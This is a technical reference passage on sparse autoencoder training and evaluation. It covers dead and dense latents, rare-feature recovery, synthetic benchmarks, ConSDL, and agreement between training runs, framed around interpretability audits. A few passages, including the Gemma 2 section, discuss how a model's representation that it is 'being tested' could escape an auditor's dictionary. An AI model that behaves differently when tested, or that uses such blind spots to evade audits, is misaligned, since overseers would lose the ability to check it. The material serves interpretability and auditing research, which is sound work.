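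A dead latent in a ReLU SAE cannot easily recover. Its value is zero on every token, and a small change to its weights leaves it at zero, so the gradient of the reconstruction loss with respect to those weights is zero.

Bricken and colleagues therefore restarted dead latents at four points during training, a method called resampling. They counted a latent as dead if it had not fired for 12,500 training steps, or about 100 million activations. Each time, they measured the SAE's loss on 819,200 random activations and drew one for each dead latent, favouring the activations with the highest loss. The chosen activation became the latent's new decoder direction, and a weaker copy became its encoder direction, so that the latent would fire only weakly and on similar inputs.

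Resampling directs latents toward the activations the dictionary reconstructs worst, but this helps capture a rare variable only if the variable occurs in the sample. By this reference's calculation, a variable active on one token in 10 million has about an 8 percent chance of appearing among 819,200 activations, and about a 28 percent chance of appearing in at least one of four such samples.

In January 2024, Anthropic reported that more than half of the latents in very large SAEs could die even with resampling, and introduced a method called ghost gradients. The method reconstructs each activation a second time, using only latents that have not activated for 2 million tokens. The second pass replaces the ReLU with an exponential function, which is never zero, so dead latents receive a training signal. An extra loss term trains them to predict the error left by the main reconstruction. The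 method roughly doubled the compute needed and often left no dead latents.

By March 2024, Anthropic had made other changes to training and no longer saw a meaningful benefit from its earlier fixes for dead latents. The setup it described in April used neither resampling nor ghost gradients. Each latent began with its encoder weights equal to its decoder direction, and the sparsity penalty rose from zero over the first 5 percent of training. Fewer than 1 percent of latents were dead at the end, and the team had used the setup with several million latents without trouble. Templeton and colleagues followed the same general approach for Claude 3 Sonnet, where it evidently worked less well. They expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents.

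### How OpenAI kept most latents alive

OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports the same problem, with up to 90 percent of latents dying without countermeasures. It attributes most of the reduction in dead latents to two changes.

One measure against dead latents was the matched initialisation that Anthropic had also adopted, in which each latent's encoder direction starts out parallel to its decoder direction. Each latent therefore begins by detecting the same direction that it adds to the reconstruction. This probably helps because a latent that fires is more likely to reduce the error from the start.

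The other was an auxiliary loss, called AuxK, that gives dead latents something to learn. It works as follows:

1. During training, flag every latent that has not fired for 10 million tokens as dead.
2. Reconstruct the activation $x$ as usual and compute the error $e = x - \hat{x}$.
3. Take the dead latents with the highest values on that token, typically 512 of them, and use only these to reconstruct the error. Call the result $\hat{e}$.
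4. Add a small multiple of the remaining error to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2$$

Dead latents never rank among the K largest, so the first term alone would not train them. The second term trains them to reconstruct whatever the live latents leave out. It adds only about 10 percent to the compute needed for training, because the SAE has already computed the encoder values.

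The team applied both changes to a GPT-4 dictionary of 16 million latents, trained on 40 billion tokens, and only 7 percent of the latents were dead. That leaves about 15 million live latents, compared with 12 million in Anthropic's dictionary, which was twice as wide. The comparison is loose because the models, layers and SAE designs all differed. A TopK SAE also has no L1 penalty, which Anthropic had identified as the cause of dead latents.

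A smaller experiment isolates the effect of the auxiliary loss. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, applied SAEs to embeddings, the lists of numbers that search systems use to compare texts. With 9,216 latents and K set to 64, an average of 2,713 latents were dead across three training runs. Adding the auxiliary loss reduced this to 38. The embeddings were the same, so most of the 2,713 latents had died because of the training method, not because there was nothing left for them to represent.

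More recent training setups are designed to prevent latents from dying in the first place. In January 2025, Anthropic described a small loss that pushes latents towards their firing threshold whenever they are inactive, and set the initial biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each token. In a dictionary of 34 million, each latent would initially fire about once every 3,400 tokens, which gives it many chances to learn before the sparsity penalty reaches full strength.

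### Why death rates differ between models

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) found that the same training settings left almost no latents dead on GPT-2 but more than 70 percent dead on AlphaFold3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. They trace the difference to activation outliers, which are dimensions of the activation vector whose average is large compared with their variation across tokens.

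To see why this matters, split a latent's encoder value into a constant part and a part that varies. If $w$ is the encoder direction and $\mu$ is the average activation, then before any bias

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

If $w$ points away from $\mu$, the constant part is negative. If it is also much larger than the varying part, the total never rises above zero and the latent never fires. Simon and colleagues measure how severe the problem is with $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation at each position. As a rough illustration, if the varying part follows a normal distribution and $\gamma$ is 6, a randomly oriented latent with a typical negative alignment would fire only on tokens where the varying part is at least six standard deviations above its average, or about one token in a billion.

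Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ closely tracked the share of latents that were dead at the start of training. The rank correlation was 0.89 for latents that never entered the top K and 0.82 for latents whose value never rose above zero. Such latents can recover once the SAE's bias has learned the average activation, but this is extremely slow when $\gamma$ is high. OpenAI's team initialized this bias to a typical activation, which should avoid much of the problem. Latents that are dead at the start of training have had no chance to learn a concept, so their number reflects the geometry of the activations.

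### Telling dead latents from very rare ones

Some latents that researchers count as dead may work properly but respond to something very rare. The calculations in this part are this reference's own. If a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens, independently from one token to the next, the probability that it stays silent for $N$ tokens is

$$(1 - p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

A latent that fires on about 3 in 10 million tokens has a 5 percent chance of never firing in a sample of 10 million tokens. If a latent never fires in such a sample, researchers can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it fires less often than about once every 3.3 million tokens. To lower that limit to once every billion tokens, they would need a sample of about 3 billion tokens in which the latent never fires.

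The frequency threshold for Claude's largest dictionary is close to one firing every 12 million tokens. A latent that fires at that average rate has a probability of $e^{-10/12}$, or about 43 percent, of not firing in 10 million tokens. It could therefore represent a rare concept perfectly and still be counted as dead.

The independence assumption makes this estimate too low. A text that mentions an obscure chemical element once will often mention it again, so firings come in clusters. If the same latent fired five times in each relevant text, such texts would appear once every 60 million tokens, and the chance that the latent would not fire at all would rise to about 85 percent.

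However, very rare latents are unlikely to explain all of Claude's dead ones. If all 34 million latents fired independently and at least once every 12 million tokens on average, we would expect at most about 15 million to be silent, but nearly 22 million were. So at least 13 million latents probably fired less often than that, or never. Many of these could still respond to extremely rare concepts.

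An occasional firing also doesn't show that a latent has learned a rare concept. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, found that many apparently dead latents did fire occasionally, but far below the rate used to define a dead latent. The paper interprets this as a sign that training had settled on a poor solution. Bricken and colleagues similarly found that more of the latents in the ultralow density cluster died with longer training, which would be expected if those latents were slowly failing. To tell a failing latent from a working detector, an auditor would need texts that contain the rare concept, and collecting them requires knowing what the concept is.

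### What revived latents learn

Reviving dead latents gives a dictionary more capacity, but the revived latents may not represent rare variables. The auxiliary loss trains them to reduce the leftover error, and a rare variable contributes very little to that error on average. Training therefore favors more common sources of error. Engels and colleagues found that much of the error in wide dictionaries seems to have little to do with missing rare variables, so revived latents may reduce that error instead.

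Rare variables are also slower to learn. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that, for an isolated variable, the average training signal to the decoder is proportional to the variable's frequency, so a latent for a variable 1,000 times rarer receives an average update 1,000 times smaller for the same error in its direction. The paper proposes a learning rule that cancels the frequency factor.

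The amount of data per latent tends to fall as dictionaries grow. For GPT-4, OpenAI's team found that the number of tokens needed for the loss to converge grew roughly in proportion to the number of latents raised to the power 0.65. With K fixed, a dictionary ten times as wide would train on about 4.5 times as many tokens, so the average latent would fire on fewer than half as many examples. The team points out that this trend must eventually stop, because otherwise the number of tokens each latent learns from would approach zero.

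The auxiliary loss might even make the rarest variables harder to detect. If a latent correctly detects something active on one token in 100 million, there is about a 90 percent chance at any moment that it has been silent for the last 10 million tokens. The auxiliary loss then treats it as dead and can train it to model other errors instead. OpenAI's researchers describe one in 10 million as "in some sense the minimum density" in their dictionaries, though they note that the low weight on the auxiliary loss may allow rarer latents to survive. It is unknown how often training overwrites a working latent in this way.

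The GPT-4 dictionary missed a lot even though nearly all its latents were alive. When the team replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of the compute. Many of the latents also fired on texts with no single clear theme. The team trained the dictionary on passages of only 64 tokens, and acknowledged that these may be too short for the most interesting behaviour to appear.

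If the dead latents in Claude's largest dictionary had been alive and had followed the same frequency rule as the others, the threshold would have fallen from about one mention in 12 million tokens to about one in 34 million. That would probably have added latents for some of the missing boroughs and elements, but a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would still have been about 30 times too rare.

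### The active budget and unreliable rare latents

Letting more latents fire on each token is a simple way to reduce the number of dead ones. In *Explanations that Transfer*, raising K, also called the active budget, from 64 to 256 cut the average number of dead latents from 2,713 to 374 without any auxiliary loss. But a larger K can make rare latents less reliable.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents that fire on a text also fire on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 at three widths and three values of K, with three training runs per combination. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and people checked that the meaning had not changed. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare latents, meaning the share that remained active on the paraphrase. Each figure is for one width or one value of K, averaged over all settings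 of the other.

| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Sensitivity fell steadily as K rose and hardly changed with width. Reconstruction improved over the same range of K, so choosing K by reconstruction error alone would have led to the least reliable setting. Common latents stayed highly stable in the main comparison, which raised width and K together.

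This happens because of how TopK selects latents. As K grows, the gap between the last latent selected and the first one rejected usually shrinks, and a small change in wording can then reverse their order. When K was 128, the gap was below 0.01 on 54 percent of test texts. Of the active latents closest to the cutoff, 94 percent dropped out when the text was paraphrased, compared with 0.6 percent of those farthest above it. Some dropped out because other latents outranked them, and others because their own value fell to zero or below. An auditor may therefore see a rare latent disappear even though the model still represents nearly the same thing.

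Huang and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by adding a loss term that keeps the latents that were active on the original text ranked above their competitors on the paraphrase. On new texts, this raised the sensitivity of rare latents in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 and barely worsened reconstruction. The gain was only 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5 1.5B, and there was no gain on Gemma 2 9B.

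These results do not show that width is harmless. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in wider dictionaries when they compared widths that differed 16-fold, whereas Huang and colleagues' main experiment covered only a fourfold range. In the Gemma test, where K stayed at 64, increasing the width from 16,384 to 65,536 lowered the sensitivity of rare latents slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647. The share of live latents fell from 76 to 52 percent, although their number rose from about 12,500 to 34,000.

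The test also has limits that matter for audits. Huang and colleagues averaged each passage's activations before applying the SAE, whereas an auditor would normally examine tokens separately. Some rare latents may respond to particular wording, and those should stop firing when the wording changes. Most importantly, "rare" here means active on 0.5 to 5 percent of activations, which is at least 60,000 times as frequent as the concepts near Claude's threshold. The averaged results leave out rarer latents because they had too few examples to measure, which excluded nearly three quarters of the live latents in the largest GPT-2 dictionary.

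## Artificial data with a known list of features

Researchers can count every variable that an SAE misses only if the data is artificial. They invent a list of variables (which they usually call features), generate activations from it, train an SAE on those activations and check which variables it found.

Artificial data is also easier for SAEs because every activation is exactly a sparse sum of directions, as SAEs assume. Curved variables and similar complications therefore cannot explain a failure. *SynthSAEBench* argues that a design that fails under these conditions has little chance of working on a real model. Success is weaker evidence, because real activations may have properties that nobody thought to include in the artificial data.

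### Building the data and scoring the result

To build the data, researchers draw a random direction $d_i$ of length 1 for each variable. For each sample, they decide at random which variables are active, draw a strength for each, and add the results:

$$x = \sum_i b_i\, c_i\, d_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 with probability $p_i$ and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is the strength. A small $p_i$ makes the variable rare.

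The usual scores compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. One method finds the closest latent for each true variable and counts the variable as recovered if the similarity exceeds a cutoff, such as 0.8. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes another method, which pairs each latent with a different variable to maximize total similarity, then averages the similarity over the pairs. Neither method checks when a latent fires. Shi and colleagues point out that a direct test must also compare the latents' values with the variables' true strengths. They also warn that recovery percentages from different studies are not directly comparable, because the data, SAE designs and matching rules differ.

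Whether missing variables lower an SAE's score depends on the scoring rule. The standard dataset in *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 variables in 768 dimensions. Some form hierarchies, so a variable for golden retrievers, for example, could be active only when one for dogs is. The benchmark recommends an SAE with 4,096 latents, which leaves at least 12,288 variables without a latent of their own. The benchmark averages its scores over latents or matched pairs, so these missing variables do not lower them.

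The best design in that benchmark was the Matryoshka SAE, which trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones. Its latents detected the variables they matched best with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes for the 4,096 most frequent variables averaged 0.97, so probes have an advantage here, as they do on real models.

### Missing variables despite enough latents

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, directly counted the variables that SAEs missed. They generated activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 variables, with about 20 active in each sample. They then trained four SAE designs: TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK. BatchTopK keeps the largest latent values across a batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each input. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, so its width and sparsity matched the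 data.

In the first experiment, all variables were equally frequent, so rarity cannot explain why a method missed them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the variables. With a cutoff of 0.8, BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200. TopK recovered 99.9 percent, which Korznikov and colleagues attribute to its stricter limit on active latents. That limit leaves training less room to find alternative decompositions.

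In the second experiment, the variables' frequencies ranged from about one sample in 316,000 to one in 16, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the variables and the others 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most frequent. Matryoshka found slightly more variables of medium frequency but missed some of the most common ones.

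These percentages correspond to surprisingly high cutoff frequencies. By this reference's calculation, if each SAE had recovered exactly the most frequent variables, the rarest variable recovered would have been active in about one sample in 1,100 for TopK and about one in 35 for the other three. The most frequent 8 percent of variables account for about 55 percent of all occurrences, and the most frequent 43 percent account for about 99 percent. An SAE can therefore miss most of the variables with little effect on its average reconstruction error.

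The simple loss calculation for non-overlapping directions predicts that a dictionary with enough latents for every variable should cover even the rare ones. But training may not find that solution, or it may find a different one that reconstructs the data about as well. Korznikov and colleagues note that both problems are familiar from dictionary learning theory. Finding the best dictionary is computationally hard in general, and the data may not determine a unique one.

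The number of variables active at once also affects recovery. In a test from *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), a training algorithm called GBA recovered nearly all of 4,096 variables in 128 dimensions, but each sample contained only three of them. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes from theory and artificial data that SAEs generally cannot recover all the true variables unless those variables are extremely sparse.

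### Partly random dictionaries on real models

If reconstruction can look good while most variables are missing, other common measures of quality might also be misleading. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B by comparing ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions. The first has a frozen decoder, whose random directions stay fixed while the encoder learns. The second has a frozen encoder, whose random weights largely determine when each latent fires. The third has a soft-frozen decoder, in which each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

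The table shows the results for BatchTopK at a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The probing rows give the accuracy of detecting a labelled concept from one or five latents. Causal editing measures whether changing the latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
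|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The team also had a language model describe latents and then predict from the descriptions which texts would activate them. Its accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one.

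No single random version came close to the trained SAEs on every measure. The paper's summary says that the random versions match trained SAEs, but it uses the best random version for each measure. Across the two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing.

The soft-frozen decoder can learn a good deal about the model's real directions, although it cannot match them exactly. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

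The experiment supports Korznikov and colleagues' narrower conclusion that good scores on these measures do not prove that a dictionary contains the model's variables. They say explicitly that they do not reject SAEs as an approach. For an auditor, readable latents and low reconstruction error are poor evidence that a dictionary is complete. The probing tests are also unlikely to reveal a missing rare variable, because they cover common concepts such as professions, sentiment and programming languages.

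### Solving for each input separately

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, October 2026) offers an explanation for such failures and a method that avoids many of them. An SAE's encoder calculates all the latent values in one step, using the same learned weights for every input. Classical sparse coding instead solves a separate optimisation problem for each input. Replacing these separate solutions with one learned function is called amortisation, and the resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap.

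The single step is inaccurate because the directions overlap. Suppose the encoder weights for a latent equal the true direction $d_i$, and write $a_j = b_j c_j$ for the true value of variable $j$. Then the encoder computes

$$d_i \cdot x = a_i + \sum_{j \neq i} a_j\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

The sum is interference from the other active variables. The artificial data in *Beyond SAEs* has 768 dimensions and about 60 active variables per sample. This reference estimates that the interference there is typically about 0.3, while an active variable has a strength of about 1. With 12,288 variables, a firing threshold of 0.8 would then activate about 44 wrong latents and miss about 17 of the 60 right ones. With 3,072 variables, the same threshold would activate only about 11 wrong latents, so a longer list of variables makes the encoder's task harder. Solving for all the latents together reduces this problem,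 because whatever one latent explains no longer counts as evidence for the others.

The method, called ConSDL, trains a dictionary as follows:

1. Hold the dictionary fixed and take an activation $x$. Starting with every latent at zero, search for the nonnegative values $a$ that minimise
$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|x - Wa - b\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$
where the columns of $W$ are the latents' directions and $b$ is the decoder bias. Each round of the search adjusts the values to reduce the reconstruction error, subtracts a small fixed amount from each, and sets any negative values to zero. On the artificial data, the search runs for 50 rounds.
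2. Keep the latents whose values are above zero and adjust those values again without the sparsity penalty. This corrects the shrinkage that the penalty causes.
3. Hold the values fixed and adjust the directions and the bias to reduce the reconstruction error. An additional penalty pushes apart latents that are active together and point in nearly the same direction, which prevents duplicates.
4. Rescale every direction to length 1 and repeat the process with the next batch of activations.

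Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on 16 datasets, each with a million samples and between 3,072 and 12,288 variables. The variables were either equally frequent or had frequencies that fell with rank, no more steeply than $1/\text{rank}$. The table shows the average similarity between the true directions and the latents paired with them. A score of about 0.15 is close to what random directions would get.

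| True variables | Frequencies | ReLU | TopK | ConSDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | Equal | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 3,072 | Proportional to 1/rank | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| 12,288 | Equal | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| 12,288 | Proportional to 1/rank | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.92 |

Unequal frequencies clearly hurt the standard SAEs when the list was shorter. With the longest list, TopK did badly even when the frequencies were equal. It did slightly better when they were unequal, probably because some variables were then common enough to learn. ConSDL scored at least 0.92 on every dataset.

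To measure the amortisation gap, the team kept the dictionaries of trained SAEs fixed and replaced the encoder's values with values solved separately for each input. With 3,072 equally frequent variables, this raised the average correlation between the latents' values and the true values from 0.86 to 0.95 for TopK and from 0.83 to 0.98 for the ReLU design. With 12,288 variables, TopK stayed at 0.02 because its dictionary did not contain the right directions. An auditor therefore cannot repair a bad dictionary by calculating its latent values more carefully after training, so the better calculation has to be part of training.

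### Limits of sparse coding and limits of the encoder

ConSDL recovered nearly all the directions from the same data the SAEs learned from, so the data contained enough information for a sparse method to identify the variables. The SAEs' failures therefore came from their usual encoder and training procedure, not from an inherent limit of sparse coding.

Solving for each input is not enough by itself, however. A matching pursuit SAE chooses latents one at a time, according to what the previous ones leave unexplained. With 3,072 variables and frequencies proportional to 1/rank, its directions scored only 0.20. *SynthSAEBench* also found that this design reconstructed activations best but recovered variables poorly, because it used chance overlaps between directions to do so. When Choi and colleagues trained ConSDL on the small language model Pythia-160M without its second step and duplicate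 penalty, 9,767 of 12,288 latents were dead. Restoring only the second step left no dead latents.

Neither study tested a dictionary with fewer latents than there were true features. Korznikov and colleagues state that the two numbers were equal, and the counts of unused latents in *Beyond SAEs* imply the same. A shortage of latents is more likely in a real model, and in Claude 3 Sonnet, larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts. A better encoder might use the available latents more efficiently, but it could not give each of a billion variables its own latent in a dictionary of 12 million.

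The rare variables in the ConSDL experiments were not very rare either. Even in the hardest dataset, the rarest variable was active in about one sample in 2,000, so it appeared nearly 500 times in the training data. The frequency threshold for Claude's largest dictionary was about 6,000 times lower than that. Korznikov and colleagues used rarer variables, but Choi and colleagues did not report testing ConSDL on that data.

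That data is also harder because 20 variables share only 100 dimensions. By a standard estimate for random directions, identifying exactly which variables are active takes about 117 dimensions, even with a perfect dictionary. The same estimate gives about 370 for the data with 12,288 equally frequent variables, well below the 768 available. ConSDL might therefore lose much of its advantage there, although TopK's success in the first experiment shows that a method can learn the directions without identifying every active variable correctly.

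The averages could hide some complete failures. A score of 0.92 could result from missing about 9 percent of the variables entirely and recovering the rest perfectly, and the missed variables would probably be the rarest. ConSDL also activated 117 latents per sample in that dataset, about twice the number of active variables, so some latents must have fired when their variable was absent.

At the opposite extreme, the six most common variables in the same data were active in every sample under the $1/\text{rank}$ rule. Their strengths still varied independently, which gave the methods a contrast to learn from. A suspicion of being tested would offer no such contrast if it stayed equally strong throughout a dataset. The variables also occurred independently, so the experiments did not test whether ConSDL can separate two that always appear together. When *SynthSAEBench* increased the correlations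 between variables, the SAEs' explained variance generally rose while their F1 fell slightly, a sign that single latents were mixing correlated variables.

ConSDL's advantage was smaller on real activations. Across two image models and two small language models, the similarity between dictionaries from different training runs averaged 0.84 for ConSDL and 0.82 for the best SAE design. In 113 language classification tasks, probes that used one or five ConSDL latents were no better than probes on the best SAEs. Training the widest ConSDL dictionary for Pythia-160M took about 10 times as long per token as training a TopK SAE, and computing its latent values took about 22 times as long. Choi and colleagues have not tested the method on models with billions of parameters.

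### Disagreement between training runs

Nobody can calculate the recovery rate for a real model, but researchers can train the same SAE twice from different random starting points. If both runs recovered the model's variables, their latents should largely agree. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that different runs shared only 30 percent of their latents in dictionaries of 131,000 latents for one part of Llama 3 8B. TopK SAEs disagreed more than ReLU SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, but not a complete list of the variables a model uses.

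Because the true variables in artificial data are known, we can check how well disagreement between runs indicates poor recovery. Across the datasets and methods in *Beyond SAEs*, agreement between runs correlated with recovery of the true variables at 0.90 for the directions and 0.99 for the latents' values. Low agreement is therefore a useful warning that a dictionary has not found the true variables.

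High agreement between runs is less conclusive. In the hardest dataset, matching pursuit runs had an average similarity of 0.60 to each other but only 0.19 to the true directions. The correlation between their latents' values was only 0.05, so an auditor should compare values as well as directions. Duplicate latents can also inflate the agreement between directions. Comparing runs cannot reveal a variable that every run misses, which is a particular danger for rare variables because the runs learn from the same few examples.

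Rare latents are also the least likely to reappear in another run. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often each latent had a close counterpart in a different run, across several models and SAE designs. The unstable latents mostly fired rarely, responded to surface features of the text, and individually contributed little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. An auditor who kept only the stable latents would discard many rare ones, possibly including one that matters for safety.

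Unstable latents may still carry real information. In an artificial example, Gerasimov and colleagues found that different runs recovered the same small subspace (the set of all combinations of a few directions) but divided it into different latents. Comparing whole subspaces between runs could therefore recover information that comparing single latents misses, but the auditor would first have to work out which latents belong together.

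## Gemma 2: latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Very common variables raise a different problem from rare ones. Many SAE dictionaries contain dense latents, which fire on more than 10 percent of tokens and in some cases on nearly half, but researchers disagree about what these latents represent. Anthropic wrote in April 2025 that its researchers had often assumed such latents were uninterpretable noise. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, a workshop paper from the same year, called it an open question whether dense latents are an unwanted by-product of training or reflect real signals in the model.

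If dense latents are noise, auditors can ignore them, but if they represent real variables, they are the most likely place in a dictionary to find something the model tracks on most tokens.

### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They trained a TopK SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, using a billion tokens of web text, and identified the subspace spanned by the directions of its dense latents. They then removed this subspace from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. For comparison, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

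With the dense subspace removed, the new SAE learned almost no dense latents, while the comparison SAE still learned many. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents levelled off within about the first 100,000 training steps and did not fall afterwards. In Anthropic's early dictionaries, by contrast, many of the ultra-rare latents died as training continued.

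These results rule out the idea that training produces dense latents regardless of the data, but they don't show that each dense latent corresponds to one variable of the model. If many sparse variables shared a few directions, a latent along one of those directions would fire often, and removing the directions would also remove the latent. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of this kind, but they can't yet distinguish them from latents that represent truly dense variables.

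Comparisons between training runs also give stronger evidence for the subspace than for the individual latents. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, found that SAEs with different random starting points learned the same dense subspace but divided it into different latents. Gerasimov and colleagues saw the same thing in their artificial example. An auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the model uses the dense subspace, but less confident that any one latent in it is a natural unit.

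### Why dense latents come in opposite pairs

Most of the densest latents have a partner that points in almost exactly the opposite direction. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent $i$ a pair score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(W^{\mathrm{enc}}_i, W^{\mathrm{enc}}_j)\,\cos(W^{\mathrm{dec}}_i, W^{\mathrm{dec}}_j)$$

To score a latent, the team compared it with every other latent, multiplied the similarity of their encoder directions by the similarity of their decoder directions, and took the highest product. Latents with nearly opposite directions score highly, since two similarities of $-0.95$ multiply to about 0.90. Nearly identical latents would too, but the team found none. Most latents that fired on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. The same trend appeared in GPT-2, in another layer of Gemma 2 2B, and in both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

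The pairs exist because latent activations cannot be negative. Suppose a variable measures how far a token is from the middle of a sentence, with negative values before the middle and positive values after it. One latent can represent only the positive values, so the SAE uses a second latent, pointing in the opposite direction, for the negative values. The two latents never fire on the same token, and together they represent a single line.

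*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives when an SAE with an L1 penalty should form a pair. For a single variable $x$ and a penalty small enough that reconstruction is nearly exact, the SAE writes $x$ as $b + z_1 - z_2$, where $b$ is the bias and at most one of the two latent values is above zero. The penalty is then proportional to the average of $|x - b|$, which is smallest when $b$ is the median of $x$. If the variable is at its minimum on more than half of the tokens, the median is that minimum, and one latent is enough. Otherwise, values lie on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs two latents. Neither can fire on more than half of the tokens, which matches the observed upper limit for dense latents.

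By this reasoning, the latent for a variable that is almost always on would fire when the variable is off. Suppose that on 90 percent of tokens a model represents that it is being tested, always at the same strength, and that on the rest it does not represent this at all. The median is then the "being tested" value, so the bias absorbs it. The dictionary's one latent for the variable points the opposite way and fires on the other 10 percent of tokens. An auditor searching for a latent that fires during tests would not find one, and the latent that does exist would not stand out by its frequency.

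SAE latents can also mix dense variables. Suppose two variables each take the values $+1$ and $-1$ equally often and independently, along perpendicular directions. Two pairs of opposite latents would represent them separately, with latent values summing to 2 on every token. Four latents, one for each combination of values, would reconstruct the same activations with a sum of $\sqrt{2}$, and so incur a lower L1 penalty. Each would fire on a quarter of tokens, and none would represent either variable alone. Dorrell shows more generally that a wide enough dictionary tends to give a separate latent to each direction from the bias in which data points lie. The theory assumes an ideal encoder, so real SAEs may behave differently.

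Some SAE designs avoid splitting a variable in two by allowing negative values. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the latents with the largest absolute values, so one latent can cover both ends of a scale. It argues that ordinary SAEs either split a two-sided concept into separate latents or lose one side. According to Dorrell, the opposite pairs disappear in SAEs that allow negative values.

### What the identified dense latents track

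Sun and colleagues then tried to work out what dense latents represent. They used the public Gemma Scope SAEs, which have about 16,000 latents each, for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They defined six classes of dense latents, each with its own automated test.

| Class | Measure | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Above 0.4, positive or negative |
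| Context binding | Share of changes in the model's text that go the intended way when researchers steer with the latent | Above 0.75 |
| Nullspace | Share of the encoder direction's length that lies in ten directions with little effect on the next token | Above 0.2 |
| Alphabet | Share of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, with the same first character | At least 0.9 |
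| Meaningful word | How well the token's part of speech predicts firing (AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) | Above 0.75 |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity with the direction of greatest variance | Above 0.75 |

Position latents track where a token is in a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. The team tested for them on 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. Those that track position in a sentence or paragraph mostly appear before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text appear throughout the model. One paragraph latent hardly responded when the team inserted extra line breaks, which suggests it tracks real paragraphs and not just formatting. It makes sense for these latents to be dense, since a model always needs information about roughly how far into a sentence it is.

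The nullspace latents are named for directions that barely affect the scores the model gives to possible next tokens. At layer 25, only 0.4 percent of latents met the cutoff for this group, but three quarters of those were dense, and they made up 40 percent of the layer's dense latents. Nullspace latents can influence the output indirectly because the model rescales each activation according to its overall size before computing the scores. A large component in one of these directions therefore shrinks everything else and leaves the model less certain. When the team removed the direction of one opposite pair, the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, fell. The effect was much smaller when the team held the rescaling fixed, which supports this explanation. Some other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so their role remains unknown.

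Alphabet latents concern the first letter of the next token. At layer 25, the model's last, 114 latents met the cutoff for this type, and 21 of them were dense, making up a fifth of the layer's dense latents. The latent for R fires on 16 percent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Narrower latents, such as one for tokens beginning with "br", fire on less than 1 percent of tokens.

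In the early layers, many dense latents distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words such as "the" and "in". On about 200,000 tokens of labelled English text, this distinction predicted when they fired with an AUC of about 0.8. Single parts of speech mostly predicted their firing less well.

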